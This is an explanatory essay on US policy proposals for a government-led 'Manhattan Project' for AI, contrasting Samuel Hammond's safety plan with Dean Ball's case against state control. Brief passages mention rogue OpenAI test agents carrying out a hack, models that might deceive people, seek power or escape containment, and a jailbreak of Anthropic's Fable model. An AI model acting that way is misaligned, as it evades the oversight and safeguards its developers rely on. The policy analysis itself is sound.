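# US policy analysts on the right and the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI

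## Background and Samuel Hammond's 2023 proposal

A Manhattan Project for AI would be a large, urgent, government-led AI programme modelled on the American effort that produced the first atomic bombs. The original ran from 1942 to 1946 under the US Army. The government owned its plants, and private contractors built them. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* likens its plant, payroll and workforce to those of the whole American car industry. It cost nearly $2 billion, or about $28 billion in 2025 dollars.

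Applying that model to AI raises the question of who would own the work and who would direct it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Hard nationalization means the government takes ownership of such companies, while soft nationalization leaves them in private hands but has the government steer them through contracts, testing, security rules, equity stakes or pressure. Usage of "soft" varies. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a free-market critique from 2026, applies it mainly to equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, while *Soft Nationalization*, an essay from 2024, uses it for everything from cybersecurity rules to shareholdings.

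Some soft nationalization has already happened. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made developers of powerful models share safety-test results with the government, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president, among other things, put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. More recently OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*

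Samuel Hammond, who was born in Canada, is chief economist and director of AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank. Its profile *Samuel Hammond* lists earlier jobs with the Canadian government, the free-market Mercatus Center and the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, where he was head of social policy. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, also worked at Mercatus, after posts at the Manhattan Institute and the Hoover Institution. In 2025 he was an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and, according to his *Biography*, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

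Ball, who argues against government control of the frontier companies, has also been a senior fellow at Hammond's foundation. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile, still listed him there in August 2026. Dina's *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026) reported that OpenAI, one of the frontier companies, had hired him in June to lead a new policy team. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) gives his title as head of strategic futures.

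### Five functions

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. He set out the details a week later in a longer post, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He began with forecasts from the site Metaculus for "weak" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks. Until recently its predicted arrival had been around 2040, but by the spring of 2023 the date had moved to 2026. Forecasters expected systems that also matched most people's physical skills to follow about five years later. The next milestone would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

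Whether that forecast came true depends on the definition. The strongest models of late 2026 can compete with a graduate at much screen-based work, which comes close to the Metaculus wording, but they are not general-purpose workers in the physical world. The worry behind the forecast remains. The R Street Institute critique mentions that Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes companies releasing models they admit they may not be able to control.

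Hammond gave his project five functions, beginning with coordination. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans to the project in confidence and develop shared safety protocols to restrain the race among themselves. The White House had recently invited the companies' leaders to meet the vice president, but Hammond dismissed such meetings as "tea and biscuits". He wanted a compulsory joint venture, overseen by officials embedded in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as the standards institute NIST.

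Another reason for compulsion is that rivals who agree among themselves to share plans or hold back products risk breaking competition law. Hammond (2023) suggested in *Developing a National AI Strategy*, a July submission to the White House, that an oversight agency might need the power to compel safety coordination that competition law would otherwise forbid.

The project would then use the companies' talent to speed up construction of data centres that the government would own and guard. These would be air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet. Hammond wanted to push models to their limits there and see whether they deceived people or sought power. He also wanted to follow a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to deliberately train some models to behave badly, which Hammond thought too risky for a private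 firm.

A later incident supports the concern about systems under test. The Harvard Crimson reported that hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents carried out a hack in July 2026. An air gap directly addresses that kind of failure, but it offers much less protection once a company sells access to a model, because customers reach the model over a network.

The third function was to compel the companies to collaborate on research into safety and into alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend. Any model that posed a safety risk would have to be trained and extensively tested in the secure facilities. Smaller independent groups, including Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, already worked on alignment. Hammond did not want to crowd them out, so he proposed giving them significant influence over the research agenda or recruiting them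 to run it.

Hammond's proposal would give academics and other outside scientists testbeds for interpretability, the study of how large models work internally. Few researchers had unrestricted access to such models, and fewer still had the computing power to run long experiments on them. To show how little anyone understood the models, Hammond cited a study in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron, or basic computing unit, in its older model GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3 percent) received an explanation that accounted for at least 80 percent of their behaviour. The most interesting neurons tend to do several jobs at once, which makes them hard to describe.

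A model with a more orderly internal structure might be easier to interpret but worse at its tasks, and Hammond saw no company eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one. He wrote that only some of the government's data centres would be top secret, while the rest would mainly serve as a jobs programme for interpretability researchers. He wanted the testbeds to build on the National AI Research Resource, a federal scheme that gives academics access to computing. Ball later co-chaired the steering committee of that scheme's pilot, so the two men's work is aligned on at least this function.

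The remaining function was a government cloud on which federal agencies could train models for their own use. It would keep sensitive data in government hands and serve as what Hammond called "a hedge against runaway corporate power". This has more to do with state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, than with dangerous models. In the July submission, he pictured Federal Trade Commission lawyers reading tens of thousands of subpoenaed emails by hand, when existing language models could in principle search them in seconds.

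### Three tiers of risk

The companies in the venture would first have to agree on which work belonged there. Hammond suggested safety tiers like those biology laboratories use.

| Tier | Work it covers | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk research and products that use or extend existing large models | Nothing new |
| Orange | Medium-risk research, such as models incrementally more powerful than GPT-4 | Disclose plans in confidence, agree to safety tests and outside audits, keep the model's weights private |
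| Red | High-risk research, including very large training runs | Train only in secured, government-owned data centres under official oversight, and work on a shared plan for building and testing the most powerful models |

The weights in the orange tier are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The green tier would have covered virtually every commercial product of 2023, so little would have changed for most of the industry.

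Every AI company under US jurisdiction would have to disclose orange and red work, while the companies in the venture would receive clearance to do red work. Membership would in effect become a licence to work at the frontier, and Hammond named as members the three companies that already led it. His plan, which he presented partly as a check on corporate power, could therefore have protected those companies from newcomers.

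Hammond proposed using the amount of computation as a "legible proxy" for deciding, before training begins, which tier a project falls into. Developers know roughly how many arithmetic operations a training run will take, and models trained with more of them have tended to be more capable. The July submission put the threshold at 10^26 operations, which would have exempted existing models but covered the next generation. Google's PaLM, the largest model of 2022, took 2.5×10^24 operations, and credible estimates for GPT-4 were around 10^25. Companies planning a run above the threshold would have to register it in advance with a coordinating agency, which would oversee outside audits and evaluations.

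The threshold would have to change over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. If a new method cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of ten, a model that would once have needed 10^26 operations needs only 10^25 and falls below the threshold. Hammond therefore wanted the agency to be able to lower the threshold and to add separate tests for dangers that the amount of computation predicts poorly, such as help with biological weapons.

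Hammond expected the rule to remain enforceable because the newest models were getting more expensive, even as any fixed level of ability became cheaper. GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million to train and GPT-4 more than $100 million, and Anthropic was telling investors that a model ten times as powerful as GPT-4 would cost $1 billion. Few companies could pay that, so an agency would have few to monitor. This argument applies only to the newest models, because many more developers can reach an ability once it becomes cheap. Lowering the threshold to cover them would extend the rule to companies far smaller than the ones he had in mind.

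Hammond proposed a compulsory public-private venture in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would keep their owners, staff and products, while the state would own the buildings and machines used for the riskiest work. In a discussion beneath *Soft Nationalization*, one contributor observes that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and Hammond's plan illustrates the difference. It is one of the more demanding forms of soft nationalization, because a company that may train its best model only in a government building loses much of its control even if its ownership doesn't change.

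In his July submission, Hammond was more cautious about timing. He proposed starting with registration and audits, and wrote that the joint venture "may become prudent" as AGI comes within reach. He now compared the venture to either the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory.

### Hammond's reasons

The proposal rests on an economic argument that companies do less alignment research than society would want. Much of this research is a public good, because a company that works out how to make powerful models safe bears the whole cost, while its rivals and everyone else share the benefit. Companies still do some of it, and Hammond saw value in OpenAI's practice of releasing models while they were still fairly weak and learning from what went wrong. But he called the shortage of access and computing for interpretability a "basic market failure", and he thought the government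 should pay for experiments with no obvious commercial value.

The most ambitious of these was to train models far larger than any company could yet afford. Hammond put the cost of the atomic bomb project at $24 billion in 2023 dollars, 120 times the highest estimate of GPT-4's training cost, $200 million. He argued that a few billion dollars would buy "an early glimpse" of systems that companies would otherwise build only years later, when computing was cheaper. If those systems deceived their operators, the government would find out in a sealed facility, with time to prepare. He called the $24 billion "pocket change" for Washington, about a sixth of what he said the country had lost to unemployment insurance fraud during the pandemic.

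Hammond disagreed with people who wanted to pause the training of stronger models. He believed that only an implausible worldwide crackdown would stop AGI. If so, a pause would give up knowledge without removing the danger, and it would make more sense to speed up research on control. He therefore chose the analogy of the Manhattan Project, which aimed to master atomic weapons rather than slow their development.

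Hammond thought ordinary regulation was too slow and too easy to divert. A US agency making a rule normally has to publish a draft, collect public comments and respond to them, often after long negotiation with other agencies. Hammond doubted that this process could keep up with a technology whose forecast arrival had just moved up by fourteen years. He also expected the industries with the most to lose from AI to capture any broad licensing scheme and redirect it to matters such as music royalties. He thought a project with a single mission, outside the usual regulatory process, would be harder to divert.

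Hammond acknowledged that a government training the most powerful model it can afford might create the superintelligence it is trying to study. He wrote that the project "runs the risk of leapfrogging" to the kind of system that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, expects to be lethal. But he argued that a controlled setting is the best place to find out whether such a leap can happen. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky's followers believe, he reasoned, either humanity is doomed whatever the government does, or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting the whole enterprise down.

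The answer assumes that someone would build the dangerous system anyway, which follows only if a pause is impossible. It also assumes that containment would hold long enough for researchers to see what they had made. If containment failed, the project would have brought the disaster forward by as many years as it was supposed to give in warning. Hammond's case is stronger for models slightly beyond the frontier, where a surprise would likely be survivable, than for jumping to the largest model the budget would allow, which he also recommended.

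### From a safety project to a race

Within eighteen months the phrase had acquired another meaning. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, sent lawmakers its annual report. All 12 members voted to approve it. In the first of ten key recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commission asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI much more strictly than Hammond's forecast did, as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

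It named two measures. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system for deciding which orders American suppliers must fill first. Both measures are ways to get more computing power built sooner, and neither provides for testing or containing models or for sharing safety research between companies.

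Like Hammond, the commission would have left the companies in private hands, but the two proposals differ over what would count as success. Hammond's project could succeed by discovering that the next generation of models was uncontrollable, which would give the government grounds to stop. The same discovery would be a setback for a programme meant to acquire AGI first, and its managers would have a reason to play it down. Hammond also wanted to calm a race among American companies, whereas the commission wanted the country to win one against China. The commission's goal had support in Washington, where Axios (2025) found a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI.

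Hammond also cared about the race. He argued in his July 2023 submission that the first nation to develop AGI and deploy it safely could gain permanent economic and technological dominance, and that this should be the primary goal of US strategy. Safety was a condition of winning in that document, which helps explain how easily others could adopt the analogy and drop the condition. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported that by March 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety were warning that a Manhattan Project approach to the global AI race could backfire. The Department of Energy, which Hammond had suggested as the home of his safety project, has since used the phrase in the commission's sense, calling on social media for a "new Manhattan Project"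 to win the AI race. Common Dreams responded with an opinion piece against the idea, *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*.

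## Dean Ball's case against government control of AI companies

Ball makes his fullest case against government control in *Clawed*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional on March 2, 2026, about a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. The essay does not mention Hammond's plan. Ten days later, Ball developed the argument in a long interview with EconTalk (2026), an economics podcast.

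### The dispute over Claude

In the summer of 2024, under President Biden, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude for classified work, which could include analysing intelligence and recommending targets to human reviewers. The contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to control lethal autonomous weapons, which Ball defines as weapons that identify, track and kill a target with no human in the loop. The Trump administration had the chance to review these terms in July 2025, and it accepted both limits and expanded the deal to as much as $200 million. Ball was working in the White House then, though not on this contract.

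That autumn a senior Pentagon official reviewed the contract again and decided that the department could not accept the limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic had agreed to drop many of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two.

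The phrase "any lawful use" matters most for surveillance. Weather apps and similar services sell records of where their users go, and the government can often buy and analyse such data without the law treating it as surveillance. Ball told EconTalk that a shortage of analysts has protected most people, because it forces agencies to save the effort for important targets. AI removes that limit, as if the intelligence agencies had hired tens of millions of people. "Any lawful use" could therefore include much of what an ordinary person would call mass surveillance, and Ball agrees with Anthropic that existing law is inadequate.

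On February 27 President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from military contracts and that the government had previously used against firms tied to foreign adversaries. They also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude, according to *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated*, a LessWrong post. The two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Claude as indispensable and the other treated it as a danger. The formal designation in March was narrower and barred contractors only from using Claude in their military work.

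Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts have disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.

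The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

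### Property

Ball thinks the Pentagon had a fair complaint because Anthropic's limits seemed to him closer to policy than to engineering. Suppliers often restrict how the military uses their products. For example, a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. But he saw Anthropic's limits as more like the manufacturer forbidding pilots to fly above a certain altitude. He wrote that the military probably should not accept such terms and that private firms should not try to set them.

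He concluded from this only that the Pentagon should have stopped buying from Anthropic, which it could have done by cancelling the contract and publicly explaining why. Other contractors were a harder problem, because Anthropic's limits would still apply to any system they built on Claude and sold to the Pentagon. Ball proposed guidance advising contractors against such terms, and a new clause in the defence procurement rules for AI in classified settings. The clause would bar main contractors from imposing policy limits or accepting them from subcontractors, and would give subcontractors a fixed period to waive theirs. If Anthropic still refused, it would lose its classified defence work but keep the rest of its business.

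Judge Lin took a similar view. She wrote in March that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. MeriTalk reports that her August ruling left the department free to choose another supplier lawfully.

Ball's argument from property concerns Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. If the ban had held, the company could not have rented cloud computing or bought chips, because the firms that sell them also work for the military. Nvidia, Google and Amazon would have had to sell their stakes in Anthropic. Ball called the ban an attempt at "corporate murder", though he doubted that Hegseth had the legal power to carry it out.

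Ball asked readers to imagine the military telling Google that it wanted to buy individual search data from around the world, to use however it liked, and that it would declare Google a supply chain risk if the company objected. Google would be paid, but it could not set terms or refuse to sell. Ball saw no difference in principle between that demand and the one Anthropic received, and he concluded that private property does not exist under such a rule. He expected investors to respond by charging AI companies more for capital, which would mean fewer data centres and power plants. He also expected foreign customers to trust American AI less.

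The argument works better against the February ban than against the March designation, which left Anthropic free to sell to everyone for non-military work. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it wrote of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Ball thinks even the narrower designation could change an industry. He wondered whether Microsoft would have become the company it is if the Pentagon had barred contractors in the early 1990s from using Windows in their military work. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

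The appeals court's majority also raised a danger that Ball's procurement clause would not remove. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Only cancelling the contract would address this, because a supplier can waive a contract term without changing how its model behaves. Yet the Pentagon seems willing to run the same risk with OpenAI. Their agreement in principle, as Ball described it, relies on technical safeguards instead of contractual limits. OpenAI's model could itself identify a request for domestic mass surveillance and refuse it.

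The case has divided the right. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) took the ruling to mean that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. AP (2026) reported that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican president's nominee, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. Ball signed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did the Foundation for American Innovation, where Hammond works, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Congress may settle whether the government can designate a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. A defence spending bill under discussion in July would forbid such designations,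 according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Liberty

If the government nationalized AI companies lawfully and paid their owners a fair price, the argument from property would be much weaker. Ball's other argument, that government control would put AI under a president with few checks, would still apply. He ended *Clawed* by urging readers not to assume that "democratic" control of AI means control by the government. In his view, elections still work, but Congress and the law restrain presidents less than they used to, a decline he has watched for 20 years under both parties. He considers the courts the one branch that still functions.

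Ball also expects people to use AI every day to learn and to express themselves, which he regards as First Amendment rights. This makes AI very different from an atomic bomb. His interviewer, Russ Roberts, asked him about a hypothetical private company that built a nuclear warhead and then withheld it because it disliked a particular war. Ball granted that the government had a fair point about contracts, but he called the general comparison between nuclear weapons and AI "quite poor". The same objection applies to the Manhattan Project as a model, because citizens had no use for the weapon the government took control of in the 1940s. If the government owned the leading AI systems, it would control a tool that people use to read, write and ask questions, including questions about the government.

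A government with a monopoly on frontier AI would also have the tens of millions of tireless analysts Ball described. In the past, a state had to recruit many willing people to watch its whole population. In June 2026, Ball warned that such a monopoly could lead to "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective", whoever was president.

He made that remark in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview about his new job. He said that he could no longer think clearly about the frontier companies without working inside one. OpenAI lets him keep writing publicly on AI policy and did not review the interview before its release. Even so, he has had a stake in the question since he joined, because nationalization would affect OpenAI and the company competes with Anthropic for the Pentagon's classified work. *Clawed* and the EconTalk interview predate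 the move.

How widely Ball's argument from liberty applies depends on the condition of American government. He told EconTalk that he might not have so much trouble trusting the executive with AI if it were 1923, or if Calvin Coolidge were president. This is consistent with his remark in June, because he blames the long growth of presidential power rather than any one president. But it makes his case a judgement about the United States today. Someone who believes that the courts can still restrain a president will find it less persuasive. One of the two rulings on Anthropic supports that belief, and the other counts against it.

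Ball told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was 80 percent or more. He differs from Hammond over what to fear from it, and thought a model was unlikely to go rogue and decide to harm people. Hammond's sealed data centres would mainly guard against that danger. If Ball is right, they would bring less benefit while still giving the state the control he fears. The hack by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 is evidence against his view that rogue models are unlikely, though it was far less serious than an AI turning on humanity.

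### What he would do instead

Ball wants strict legal limits on how the government uses AI, especially for surveillance and autonomous weapons. He favours entity-based regulation of AI companies, in which officials oversee each company as a whole, as they do with banks, instead of approving each product. He and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in 2025.

Such oversight would not need the constantly adjusted computing threshold behind Hammond's tiers. It would also cover what companies do with models they have not released. Ball pointed out in June that companies will increasingly make their most important decisions before any public release, when rules that apply only on release do not cover them. Bank supervision is intrusive, however, and American examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. A comparable regime for AI would place officials inside the companies,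 somewhat as Hammond's joint venture would, but the companies would keep their own data centres and would not have to work together.

Ball, like Hammond, sees competition law as an obstacle to cooperation on safety, but he is interested in a voluntary solution. Under it, the Federal Trade Commission would publish a letter promising not to treat a narrow agreement to slow down as a cartel. He warns that companies could use safety as a pretext for hurting their rivals, so the agreement would need careful limits.

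In a national emergency, the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim priority access to a company's computing power without seizing its property. Ball accepts that this power exists, and the AI Action Plan he drafted alludes to something similar. He doubts that Washington would use it to commandeer data centres, because the state and the companies need each other. He also thinks that once every bank and university relies on AI, they will all have reason to oppose confiscation. Priority access differs from the threat to force Anthropic to supply its product on terms it had rejected.

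Ball is open to sharing the industry's profits, but he would give the shares to households rather than the government. His view differs somewhat from that of his new employer, which has reportedly discussed giving the government a stake.

### Power in private hands

One objection to Ball's case is that, without government control of the frontier companies, unelected executives will make decisions that affect everyone. Ball accepts much of this. When Roberts asked him for the best case against Anthropic, he answered that the company was using private power to set public policy, and that there was some truth in the charge. He thinks Anthropic should have refused in 2024 to sell the Pentagon anything until Congress had written the two limits into law. But his preferred remedy depends on Congress, and he has written in Hyperdimensional that passing a law is "increasingly a joke" in America.

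Ball still fears private power less than public power, because companies have no monopoly on legitimate violence and face competitors. Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems, but he noted that this could change. Competition offers less protection when only a few companies can build the best models, and none against a model that a company uses only internally. Ball knows how strong companies can become, and told 80,000 Hours that the most successful "conquerors" of the modern era are businesses, not countries.

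Ball's two arguments lead to different conclusions about Hammond's proposed hedge against corporate power, a government cloud where agencies' models would be trained. The cloud would take nothing from any company, and it might have protected Anthropic's property, because a Pentagon with a good model of its own would have had little reason to threaten the company. But if the Pentagon no longer needed a private supplier, nobody outside the government could refuse to let it use AI for mass surveillance, and Americans would have to rely entirely on the law and the courts to prevent it.

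## Can the government run such a project without slowing AI?

Hammond wrote in his 2023 post for the Foundation for American Innovation that powerful AI would require Washington to act "with a nimbleness not seen in generations". Skeptics doubt that Washington can do this, or that AI would keep advancing at its present rate once officials decided who could train which models, and where. A government could build its data centres on schedule and still hold back the companies working inside them.

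### The money

Hammond puts the cost of the atomic bomb project at $24 billion, enough for 120 training runs at his upper estimate for GPT-4 and far more than any company was spending on a single model in 2023. Reports put private investment in AI in 2026 at roughly $700 billion, much of it for data centres and chips. At that rate, $24 billion would cover 12 to 13 days of investment, and less than four weeks even if the true figure were half as large.

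Hammond asked for only "several billion dollars" of that. Five billion dollars would have bought 25 training runs at the price he gave for GPT-4, but private investors now spend that much in under three days. To stay years ahead of the companies, the government would probably have to spend roughly as much as they do, which makes this part of his plan much harder than it looked in 2023.

A project limited to safety research would need much less. Companies spend heavily on serving customers, which a laboratory that tests models doesn't have to do. It needs access to the best models, enough computing power for long experiments and people who know how to run them. A few billion dollars a year would buy plenty of computing power. Hiring may be harder, because federal salaries are far below what the companies pay. Hammond's plan partly avoids this problem by compelling the companies to contribute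 their experts.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Skeptics also point to the government's handling of nuclear technology after the war. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime plants, laboratories and staff. An article on the technology site OODA Loop presents the commission as a warning against having the government own AI infrastructure while companies operate it, an arrangement close to what Hammond proposed for the riskiest work. The article criticizes the commission for putting weapons ahead of civilian nuclear power, which it says could have made electricity almost free.

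The commission's early years support part of this. The 1946 law barred private companies from owning reactors or their fuel, and the commission concentrated on building up the stockpile of bombs. An experimental government reactor in Idaho first generated electricity in 1951, enough to light four bulbs. Congress changed the law in 1954 to let companies own power reactors.

The charge is harder to sustain after that. The commission paid for much of the research behind civilian reactors, and it owned the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the country's first full-scale nuclear power station, which opened in 1957. Its design came from the navy's submarine programme, so military work helped civilian power as well as competing with it. Private demand was weak for other reasons. Coal was cheap, and insurers would not fully cover a serious accident until Congress capped the industry's liability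 in 1957.

Utilities ordered many reactors from the mid-1960s, while the commission still existed. They later cancelled more than a hundred, mostly after Congress abolished the commission in 1974. By then construction costs and interest rates had risen, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast, and safety rules were getting stricter. In France, a state-owned utility built a fleet of reactors that still supplies about two-thirds of the country's electricity. Nuclear power was unlikely to be almost free under any owner, because most of its cost comes from building the plant.

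State control probably delayed American nuclear power by some years before 1954, but it does not explain the industry's later troubles. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it up partly because critics thought promoting the industry made it lenient on safety. Hammond's project would have a similar conflict, since its officials would help build the most powerful models and also judge whether they were safe.

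### Thierer's four dangers

Adam Thierer makes a broader case against government control in his June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute. He thinks nationalization would reduce innovation and competition, encourage cronyism, weaken the United States against foreign rivals and threaten free speech. He applies all four objections to both soft and hard nationalization, because he expects officials in either case to start choosing which companies and technical approaches succeed.

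He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that markets reveal which ones do by letting many firms try. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and he doubts that an agency would have picked them. He thinks this openness is also America's main advantage over its rivals, and that America would give it up by copying the centralized methods of authoritarian states.

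Thierer's discussion of cronyism draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that regulators come to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies they oversee. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines' hold on the board was too strong for the board to be reformed, and he helped abolish it.

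The airline board is a good comparison for Hammond's joint venture, because officials who admit three companies to frontier work have much the same power as officials who decide which airlines may fly a route. The comparison doesn't suit a testing laboratory, which doesn't need to control prices or keep anyone out of the market. Thierer also credits private enterprise for America's success in computing and leaves out the Defense Department, which paid for the network that the internet grew from.

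The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and Thierer fears that officials with a similar stake in an AI company would threaten free speech by putting pressure on what its models tell people. That fear is reasonable for shares that carry a veto, but it applies less to government-funded safety research, which gives officials no such right. Thierer would rather address AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry.

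### The federal review of new models

The government began a smaller experiment in controlling AI on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

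Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for these models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose with officials. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory licence or approval.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from two of the company's models. One was Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. The other was Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 that Anthropic offered to trusted organizations without the same safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

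The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says officials had reportedly acted because Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. But it said the government should have the power to block unsafe models, under a law with a clear and fair process.

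The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the model returned the next day after 19 days offline. The Commerce Department's AI lab had tested a new safety filter. The law firm Steptoe lists the other conditions: Anthropic promised to search its models for security weaknesses, involve officials in later releases and tell them when it found people misusing the models.

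Something similar but milder happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI opened the model on June 26 to only about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It launched the model publicly on July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began.

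The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, roughly on time, but did not publish it. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen it, while officials had largely left out open-source developers. This supports Thierer's warning about favoured companies. Hammond raised a related worry in 2023, writing that a European plan to ban unlicensed language models would "strangle open source research".

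*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A new White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October and has 120 days to recommend what should come next, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete. He suggested dividing regulation among several agencies, and sees outside audits and reports to company boards as a serious check on the companies.

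### What a delay costs

Ball thinks even a delay of two or three weeks is expensive. He explained why in "35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do", a post he published on the day OpenAI began its limited preview. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball writes that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profit margins fall. Every week of waiting therefore leaves developers less time to recover that cost.

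If that period lasts 26 weeks, GPT-5.6's 13-day delay would use up about 7 percent of it, and Fable's 19 days offline about 10 percent. The real loss depends on whether competitors are delayed too. If a review delays every leading company equally, each still gets about as much time at the frontier, but it starts later. If it stops only one company, as the export controls did for the two weeks before OpenAI's preview, that company's rivals use the time to catch up.

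Ball also doubts that anyone would build $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies that Washington might approve. His objection applies to lasting restrictions, and the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 ended quickly. They could still discourage investors, who don't know whether the next ones will end as quickly.

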